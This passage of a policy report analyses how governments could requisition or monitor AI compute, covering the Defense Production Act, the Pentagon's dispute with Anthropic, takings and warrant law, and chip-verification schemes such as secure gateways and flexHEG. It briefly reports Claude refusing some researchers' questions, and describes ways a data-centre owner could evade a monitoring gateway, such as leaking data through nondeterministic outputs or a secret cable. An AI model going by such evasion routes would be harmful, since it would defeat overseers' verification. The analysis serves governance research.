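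Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can keep using existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The 1990–91 lapse covered most of the Gulf War airlift. When the military called up the second stage of its reserve fleet in January 1991, the Act had been out of force for about three months, but the airlines had signed contracts.

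Some parts of the Act never expire, including the liability shield and a section that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval. Trump invoked that section in June 2026 so that weapons manufacturers could discuss shortages together, as CBS News reports in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Competitors who plan their supplies together normally risk breaking antitrust law, but the Act gives them a defence. AI and cloud companies could use a similar agreement to plan a shared reserve of accelerators, without anyone being forced to contribute.

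### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

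The Pentagon's aim was to remove safeguards. Rozenshtein considered two ways in which it might have tried to do this under Title I.

The government could have demanded Anthropic's existing model without the contractual restrictions. It could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service, and that it sold unrestricted access to nobody. Rozenshtein thought neither side had an overwhelming case, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

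The Pentagon could have gone further and demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts are reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws. But the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic might also have argued that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech by making it build a model that expressed values the company rejected. No court has settled that question.

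A simpler reason to make the threat was that it might have worked without a court ruling on it. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the government seems not to have issued an order under the Defense Production Act. Instead, on 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two other laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts. That designation was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, which implied that the military could not do without Claude.

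Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found one unlawful in August and said the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but in the meantime the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

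The appeals court didn't require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges considered this fear reasonable. They also concluded that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term rather than for its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

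The Pentagon had a serious argument, since voters can remove the officials who decide how the military uses force, but not a supplier's executives. Still, Anthropic lost government business for keeping limits it regarded as safety measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

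A new power to commandeer compute or models for safety could also be stretched beyond its original purpose. Congress created the Defense Production Act to mobilise industry for war, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool of economic intervention. A narrower law could list the emergencies it covers, require a judge's approval and forbid orders that weaken a model's safeguards. The last rule would still be open to dispute, because an official who wanted a model to stop refusing instructions could say that the change would make it more reliable. A similar argument succeeded in the appeals court.

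### When does a demand become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes movable goods such as accelerators, as well as land. Whether a demand counts as a taking depends heavily on its form. Requiring an owner to house a box the size of a book may be a taking even when an order that closes a business is not.

*Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to let a cable television company attach equipment to their buildings, including a cable about half an inch thick. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small. A law that made a data centre accept a government-owned sensor indefinitely would fall under this rule.

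The rule wouldn't necessarily make monitoring expensive. Landlords in New York usually received $1, and the Court didn't hold that this was too little. The Court also distinguished equipment owned by someone else from equipment that the law requires property owners to install themselves, such as smoke detectors. A legislature could therefore require data centres to buy and own approved sensors. The data centres would bear the cost, but they would have a much weaker claim for compensation under *Loretto*.

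A government can also take property by giving outsiders a right to enter it repeatedly. California once let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that even this limited access was a taking, because it removed the farmers' right to keep the organisers out. A law that gave outside evaluators a standing right to work in a company's offices might fail for the same reason unless the government paid the company.

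Under the Court's ruling, a government can still require reasonable access for safety inspections as a condition of a benefit such as a permit or licence, if the inspection relates to the reason for the permit. But training a model or running a data centre generally requires no federal licence, so Congress would have to create one or attach the condition to something else it provides. The ordinary right to do business may not count as such a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that they received the right to sell the rest in return. The Court held that selling raisins was not a special government benefit.

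Evaluators could also take property by revealing what they learn. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators to get its products approved. The Court treated trade secrets as property and held that disclosing them could be a taking if the law had guaranteed secrecy when the company submitted the data, but not if the company had known that the regulator might disclose them. An AI access law should therefore specify from the beginning which findings evaluators may publish, because the government might have to pay if Congress guaranteed secrecy and later allowed disclosure.

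The government may owe nothing when it only orders an owner to stop operating. In 1942, American officials closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more important wartime production. The mine owners sought compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. An emergency order to switch off a model looks more like this case than like the government borrowing a company's chips, so the company could lose far more from a shutdown than from a loan and still receive less compensation.

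### When do inspectors need a warrant?

Even if the government pays compensation, its inspectors may need a warrant to enter over the owner's objection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business refused to let a workplace-safety inspector into the areas closed to the public. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, but that a judge could issue one without evidence of a violation if the visit was part of a neutral inspection plan. A regulator could meet this standard by choosing data centres at random from a list.

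The exception for closely regulated industries probably doesn't cover AI companies. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel could be punished for refusing before it had a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It declined to add hotels despite centuries of licensing rules, so a data centre would have difficulty qualifying under laws only a few years old.

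These rules would slow routine inspections slightly but wouldn't prevent them. A company that expected a judge to approve the visit would have little reason to insist on a warrant each time. In an emergency, officials can sometimes enter without one. A warrant also helps the government answer a takings claim, because *Cedar Point* treats a lawful search as something owners never had the right to refuse.

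### What would 1,000 accelerators cost?

Suppose the government takes 1,000 accelerators from a cloud company for 90 days to test a dangerous model. That comes to 1,000 × 90 × 24 = 2.16 million accelerator-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's British donation, the market rent is $5.4 million. Prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, and at $4 an hour the rent would be about $8.6 million.

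Compensation for a temporary taking usually starts from market rent, but the owner may lose much more, particularly if customers leave. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during and after the Second World War. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that because the government had taken over a working business, it had to pay for any lasting loss in the value of the company's customer base as well as rent for the building and machines.

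This rule might not help the cloud company. Courts don't normally award compensation for lost business when the government takes only premises or equipment, and 1,000 accelerators are a small part of a large cloud company. The owner would have a better argument if the government took over a whole data centre and its staff.

The table gives invented figures for the other losses, in a case where one of the displaced customers is an AI developer whose next model comes out late.

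| Loss | Who bears it | Amount | Would a court award compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rent | Cloud company | $5.4 million | Yes |
| Moving customers' work off the chips and back | Cloud company | $0.6 million | Probably, as part of a fair rent |
| Refunds and penalties owed to customers | Cloud company | $1 million | Probably not |
| Customers who never return | Cloud company | $3 million | Only if *Kimball Laundry* applies |
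| Profit lost through the late model release | AI developer | $20 million | Almost certainly not |

A court would probably award $6 million, or 20% of the total loss of $30 million. If *Kimball Laundry* applied, the award could reach $9 million. The cloud company would then recover 90% of its own loss, but the developer would still receive nothing.

The allowance for moving costs follows from *United States v. General Motors* (1945), in which the Army took part of a warehouse for a year. General Motors had to clear out its stock, and the Court held that this expense should affect the rent. The developer's position resembles the buyer's in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the manufacturer's output. The Court refused compensation because it found that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without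 taking it. The developer might not be able to recover from the cloud company either, if the government acted under the Defense Production Act and section 707 applied.

Owning the chips would not help the developer much. Courts are wary of awarding profits on a product that hasn't been released, because nobody can show how well it would have sold. But a large developer could probably avoid most of the delay. For OpenAI, 1,000 H100s would be about 0.06% of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The $20 million loss is more realistic for a small developer that rents most of its chips from one company.

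A priority order would be simpler than taking the chips, because the government would pay the cloud company's normal price as a customer and the company wouldn't have to wait for a court to decide what it was owed. A claim for compensation can take years, though courts add interest for the delay. The government wouldn't pay for a late model release under either route, which is one reason an owner might prefer a standby contract whose price reflects that risk.

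### Asking first in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, and ministers must need the regulations urgently because existing powers may not be enough. Regulations made after an AI system had disabled hospitals or electricity supplies could probably meet both conditions. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and they would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones.

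The Act doesn't explicitly require ministers to ask owners before giving orders. But ministers would find it hard to show that requisition was necessary if a willing owner could have supplied the same thing. They don't appear to have used these emergency powers even in the pandemic, when the National Health Service contracted for private hospitals' capacity. The phrase "with or without compensation" would make owners nervous, although human-rights law would normally require some payment.

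Under the EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 and applicable since May 2026, the European Commission can formally ask a company to prioritize an order for goods needed in a crisis, at a fair price. National governments, acting together in the Council, must first declare an emergency. The company can refuse. If it accepts, the order takes precedence over its other contracts, and the company isn't liable to other customers for the resulting delays.

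This gives a willing company much of the protection that section 707 provides in the United States, without forcing an unwilling one to take part. However, the procedure covers goods, so it might help a government buy chips in an emergency but not rent time on them.

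## Would data-centre owners accept inspectors and monitoring devices?

If governments agreed to limit dangerous AI training, each would want proof that the others were complying, and most of that proof would be inside private data centres. Researchers have proposed inspections, cameras, devices on the network cables and chips that report on themselves. Commercial owners don't seem to have hosted the more advanced devices yet. The best evidence of what they would accept comes from recent checks on the location of AI chips, and from the chemical industry, which has admitted international inspectors since 1997.

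### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would have to count declared chips, look for undeclared ones, and confirm what each known cluster is computing. Baker and colleagues treat the last two tasks as parts of one problem, because an owner can hide forbidden work either in a secret building or on declared chips.

Satellites and electricity records can help find large buildings, but the other two tasks usually require something on the owner's premises. An owner can use the same accelerators to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, and the building looks much the same from outside.

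Owners might prefer monitoring to switching off their chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require them to switch chips off if inspectors couldn't confirm that the chips were doing permitted work. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose $6 million of rent a day. A monitoring device that let owners keep serving customers would be worth a lot to those facing that loss, but not to others.

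### Inspections and cameras

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection might work. The owner first sends a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then visit and check a random sample of chips against the list. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

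Inspectors need to do more than read serial numbers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men put stickers with real serial numbers on dummy servers to fool inspectors, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

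Those tests cause some downtime. If each of the 300 checks took an eight-chip server out of use for an hour, the lost rent would total $6,000. The loss could be much larger during a big training run, because the chips have to stay synchronised and removing one server can interrupt the others. Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by testing servers during scheduled maintenance, but the owner would then know when to expect them.

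Cameras cause almost no downtime after installation. Data centres already use them for security, so the new burden would be letting outsiders install their own or watch the footage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters equipment. The footage might reveal the layout of the owner's network or the arrival of a new type of server, but not what the chips are computing.

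### A gateway that records fingerprints

A network device could help to answer that question. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a secure gateway through which all data would enter and leave a data centre. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that the owner can't hide messages in those fields or in the timing.
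2. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of this signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. The owner stores the original data. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and compares the results.

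The inspectors never see the data, and they need to challenge only a small sample of the records. If the owner misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

The gateway would slow traffic slightly, perhaps holding packets for about ten milliseconds. The owner would also have to store everything that passed through it for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues think this storage would cost very little compared with the data centre. They expect the main cost of a demonstration device to be several months' pay for a few engineers, with the parts costing less.

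They haven't yet tested the complete design on real equipment. The design also has a serious gap, because AI models don't always produce exactly the same answer when rerun, and an owner could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the models' answers exactly repeatable would narrow the gap.

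The gateway monitors only what crosses the boundary, so it can't directly prevent a forbidden computation whose results stay inside. The owner could also bypass it with a second, secret cable. Inspectors would still need to check the building.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would place a security processor beside each AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. Both would be inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tries to tamper with it. The security processor could report a violation or, in some designs, block it.

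Rival governments would have to trust the processor. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes, among other solutions, designing it jointly or having two blocs each supply a processor and requiring the two processors to agree. An international body would oversee production and test a random sample. If it tested one device in 1,000 and an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, it would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

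Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to avoid this problem. Each side checks the other's equipment through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have sabotaged. But the gateway monitors much less of what happens inside the cluster than a flexHEG would.

The cost of flexHEG is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie mention security equipment adding 5% or 10% to the cost of a chip, but only as an illustration. If an accelerator cost $30,000, a 5% increase would add $150 million to the price of 100,000 accelerators. Owners would also worry about who could later change the rules the processor enforces, since a processor that can block a dangerous training run could also block a legitimate one.

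| Measure | Downtime | What outsiders might learn | Main expense | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspection | Hours for sampled servers | Number of chips, layout and perhaps customers' names | Inspectors and escorts | Now |
| Cameras on the chips | Very little | Layout, staff movements and new equipment | Installation and people to watch | Now, if owners allow access |
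| Secure gateway | Installation, then slight delays | Hashes and traffic volumes, with contents going to a secure facility | Devices, storage and the separate facility | Untested |
| FlexHEG | Installation, unless built into new chips | Whether work follows the rules, with details depending on the design | New or modified hardware | About 2 to 5 years for the main design |

### Why the readiness estimates differ

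The dates for inspections, cameras and flexHEG come from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 and had low confidence in most of their estimates. They assumed political support comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They thought engineers could design and test, in less than two years, one version of flexHEG that could be fitted to existing chips. Mass-producing and fitting it might take another year.

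Estimates for features built into the chip itself are longer. For the on-chip meters mentioned earlier, Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development and another four years for replacing hardware. Separate devices are faster partly because they can be added to existing chips, so owners don't have to wait for those chips to wear out.

Another disagreement is about whom the devices must withstand. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to four years before a chip's location could be checked remotely, because they imagined a powerful government trying to steal the secret key that identifies the chip. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could do such checks within about a year, because they mainly want to make smuggling more expensive, and a method can help with that even if a government could defeat it.

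Ansari argues that monitoring devices only need to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not prevent it. That would be easier to achieve, but someone would have to visit the site to check for damage, so owners would host inspectors as well as devices.

### A scheme with 90% of the chips

Inspections and monitoring devices can show only what happens at the sites they cover. A voluntary scheme can therefore verify that the owners who join follow the rules, but not that nobody else is training a forbidden model.

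*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. If the owners of 90% of them joined an inspection and monitoring scheme, about 2 million chips would remain outside it. Suppose 100,000 of those were H100s in one cluster, which would be 0.5% of the world's chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three days. In 90 days it could perform about 30 times that amount.

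Perfect inspections of the other 18 million chips would reveal nothing about this cluster. Suppose officials start with a 20% suspicion that someone is secretly training a forbidden model. If a violator chose chips at random, finding nothing on 90% of them would reduce that suspicion to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

But a violator who could avoid inspection would always choose chips outside the scheme. The inspections would then leave the suspicion at 20%, however many owners had joined.

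The scheme would still help investigators focus on the remaining 10%, provided they knew who owned it. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to their owners, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch had confirmed the sites of only 15% of the world's chips, though it was looking only for large data centres.

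Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The owner of the 100,000-chip cluster could spread it over 20 buildings with 5,000 chips each. Training across distant sites is harder, but Scher and Thiergart expect the techniques for it to improve. If dangerous models also need less compute in future, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do.

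New chips are easier to track than old ones because very few factories make them. An agreement could require every new chip to go to a monitored site, but governments would still need to find those already sold. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. These measures need no new technology and could reveal a site that satellites miss.

A mandate would make it an offence not to declare a cluster, though officials would still need a way to find hidden ones. Under a voluntary scheme, an owner who refuses to join breaks no rule, and officials who discover the owner's cluster may have no right to check what it is being used for.

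### Chip location checks as a live test

To keep exported chips from reaching China, Nvidia and the US Congress are already testing how far owners will accept the least intrusive kind of monitoring. An AI agreement could use the same method.

A chip can show roughly where it is by using a secret key to identify itself to a server in a known place. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the question and answer take ten milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip wasn't in China. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is being used for, and it can't locate unplugged chips.

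In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free location tool that it didn't at first require cloud companies to use. In early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly making participation in a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, it said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

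The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's estimate, which includes chips from other makers. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The company had disclosed no penalties for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

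The new requirement shows that a supplier can impose a device on data centres in several countries without a treaty. It isn't good evidence that owners welcome monitoring, because a neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse, even though no law compels it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require tracking of exported chips. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) allowed tracking through inspections, company statements or location signals. Inspections and statements would be easier for chipmakers than location signals, but relying on statements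 would mean trusting the companies that make them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the bill and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes the association's technical objection less convincing.

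The Senate had put the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill by early November, although the Trump administration hadn't endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

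Nvidia announced its requirement the same week its chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggling. The threat of a law probably influenced the company. Unlike Nvidia's rule, the Act would cover other chipmakers and customers that aren't neoclouds. Neither would cover chips that stay in the United States, where an AI agreement would also need to apply.

### How chemical plants came to admit inspectors

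The best precedent for inspecting private sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries. Its inspectors visit commercial plants because many chemicals used to make medicines, plastics or pesticides can also be used to make weapons.

Chemical companies' trade associations advised the negotiators for years, and at a conference in Canberra in 1989 they publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons. They wanted rules that protected trade secrets and didn't burden plants that posed little danger. They also had a commercial interest in the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. When the US Senate was debating the treaty in 1997, the American industry's association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports.

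Several governments held trial inspections at working plants before they had finished the treaty. Britain also practised short-notice inspections at its military sites. Officials learned from these exercises which records inspectors needed and how a site could answer inspectors' questions without revealing everything.

They helped develop "managed access", in which the site controls how inspectors see sensitive areas but must still try to satisfy them. Under the treaty's rules, staff can cover equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers. They can limit a chemical test to showing whether a banned substance is present, so it doesn't reveal the plant's recipe. They can let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the site refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is there.

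The treaty limits how long inspectors can spend at a plant. Routine visits can last up to 24 hours at most types of commercial plant and up to 96 hours at those handling more dangerous chemicals. In the years before the pandemic, inspectors made 241 industrial visits a year. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so each would be visited about once every 20 years on average, though inspectors visit the riskiest plants more often.

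Governments have also argued over how many visits the treaty's inspectors should make to ordinary chemical plants that don't handle the listed chemicals. A 1998 American law forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad and lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other countries could demand the same exceptions, which would weaken the inspection system.

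The treaty also partly addresses the coverage problem by letting any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, whether or not that country has declared the site. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member executive council vote against it. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a real dispute.

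Chemical companies had to admit inspectors to their plants once their country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although in the United States an owner can insist on a warrant. This precedent shows that an industry can support compulsory inspections if it helps to design them, but it isn't evidence that data-centre owners would host inspectors without a law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

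Managed access would suit some inspections of data centres. To show that 5,000 chips were switched off, an owner could cover the labels and network cables and let inspectors check the power supply. To show that the chips were still in the building, the owner could uncover a random sample of serial numbers.

Showing what the chips had computed would be much harder. A chemist can test for one banned substance without learning the rest of a plant's recipe, and traces may remain after production stops. But a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks exactly like one that served customers. The best evidence is the code and data, which are also the owner's most valuable secrets. The gateway is meant to protect these secrets by giving inspectors hashes and sending the underlying data to a secure facility, but owners would have to trust that facility.

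Inspectors would also have to come far more often. Someone could complete a large training run between two annual visits, so occasional inspections would need support from devices that record continuously.

Chemical companies were giving up a product that few of them wanted to sell, but an AI agreement might restrict the training of new models, from which many of the data-centre owners' largest customers plan to make money. A cloud company also holds many customers' secrets, and its contracts may forbid it to show their work to anyone. Cloud companies will therefore probably accept checks on the number and location of their chips long before they accept checks on what those chips compute.

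## What makes owners willing?

The risk to secrets is only one of the drawbacks an owner weighs before agreeing to a request. The first section combined them all into a single figure, *c*, but a government trying to change an owner's mind needs to know which drawback is making the owner refuse.

### The owner's inequality

An owner who cares only about money agrees to a request if

*P* + *b* + *qm* > *c* + *l* + *s* + *k*.

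As before, *q* is how much refusal raises the probability of a mandate, and *m* is what the mandate would cost the owner. The direct cost *c* now covers only staff, equipment and downtime. The table defines the other terms and gives invented figures for a cloud company that a government has asked to host a monitoring gateway for a year.

| Term | Meaning | Without a liability shield | With a shield |
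|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | Payment for hosting | $2 million | $2 million |
| *b* | Private benefit, such as reputation or government business | $3 million | $3 million |
| *qm* | Expected cost of being regulated instead (10% of $60 million) | $6 million | $6 million |
| | **Total gain from agreeing** | **$11 million** | **$11 million** |
| *c* | Direct cost | $3 million | $3 million |
| *l* | Expected liability | $5 million | $1 million |
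| *s* | Value of the secrets that hosting might expose | $2 million | $2 million |
| *k* | Ground lost to rivals that don't host | $2 million | $2 million |
| | **Total cost of agreeing** | **$12 million** | **$8 million** |

The liability figure assumes a 2% chance each year that the gateway fails, interrupts customers' work and leads to claims of $250 million. That averages $5 million a year, and the company refuses. If a new law blocks most such claims and cuts the chance of having to pay to 0.4%, the average falls to $1 million and the company accepts.

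The shield doesn't make the gateway more reliable, so customers would bear the $4 million a year that the company no longer expects to pay. The government could instead have persuaded the company by raising its payment by a little more than $1 million, without weakening customers' rights.

A 2% chance of losing $250 million could worry executives much more than a certain bill for $5 million, even though the average loss is the same. A shield or government insurance might therefore persuade a company that had turned down a higher payment.

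### Who should pay for the monitor?

The owners of American herring boats have spent years in court over the cost of carrying monitors. Under a rule that took effect in April 2020, the National Marine Fisheries Service could require a boat to carry a monitor and pay for the monitor's time. The monitors were meant to improve estimates of the catch, including fish that crews throw back. The agency put the cost at $710 a day, which could reduce the fleet's annual returns by about 20%, according to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2022).

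The same daily fee burdens some boats more than others. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Rule Requiring Fishermen to Pay* (2026) describes boats that freeze their fish on board and stay at sea for 7 to 14 days, compared with two or three days for other herring boats. A monitor would cost them between $4,970 and $9,940 a trip. The group, which represents the boats' owners, says the fee can exceed a day's profit.

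The owners challenged having to pay for monitors rather than having to carry them. In the question they put to the justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2023), they complained that space on a fishing boat is scarce, but they accepted that the law lets the agency put observers there. They argued that Congress had allowed the agency to charge for observers in only three situations, none of which applied to herring. The government replied that the fee is a cost of complying with the rule, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026).

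The case became famous because the U.S. Supreme Court used it, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), to tell judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay. A Rhode Island court then upheld the fee in a companion case, as Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen’s Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* (2025) reported, and the owners appealed.

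Meanwhile the agency stopped assigning monitors in April 2023, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Industry-Funded Monitoring Omnibus Amendment for New England Fisheries*. In a May 2026 letter that appears alongside Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Area 1A 2026 Effort Controls* (2026), the agency admitted that monitoring had never reached the intended 50% of trips. It had fully reimbursed the boats for the two years the programme partly operated, and then lacked the resources to continue. It asked the regional fishery council to consider withdrawing the rule.

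The 20% loss of returns was therefore a forecast, and the owners seem never to have borne it. The episode is good evidence that owners will fight a cost of that size even when they accept the monitor, but it shows little about how many would have cooperated if the government had guaranteed payment from the start.

A similar fee would be small for a large AI company. Six evaluators at $1,000 a day would cost $1.5 million for 250 working days. Paying evaluators from public funds or an industry-wide levy would still be better for their independence.

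Owners can also receive rewards other than cash. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, list a lighter regulatory burden, a head start in developing new skills and a better reputation with customers. In its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals, and promised to treat those that refused no differently from those that joined. But the EPA's later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits, according to Innes and Sam (2008).

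A regulator could offer AI companies something similar, such as a faster review of a new model for a developer that already hosts evaluators. The public would lose little if the evaluators had already done part of the regulator's work, but the trade wouldn't be worthwhile if the regulator gave up checks that the evaluators couldn't replace.

### Protection from lawsuits and disclosure

A company that detects hackers on its network can help others by sharing what it learned, such as the internet addresses the attack came from. But it may fear lawsuits over customers' data, or trouble with antitrust authorities if it shares information with competitors. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove these fears while keeping sharing voluntary.

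Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing cybersecurity information if the sharing followed the act's rules. A company sharing with the federal government generally gets this protection only if it uses an official process run by the Department of Homeland Security (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2016). This condition gives companies a reason to send their warnings where the government can distribute them quickly.

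The law also lowers *s*, the value of the secrets exposed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, information that companies share under the act is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections* explains that companies can also remain anonymous when they use the government's automated sharing service.

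According to Mondaq's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, the protection covers sharing or receiving information, but not liability for the breach itself. If hackers steal card numbers from a shop, customers can't sue the shop for passing on the hackers' addresses, but they can still sue it for losing the numbers. A company that expects a warning to draw attention to its negligence may therefore still keep quiet.

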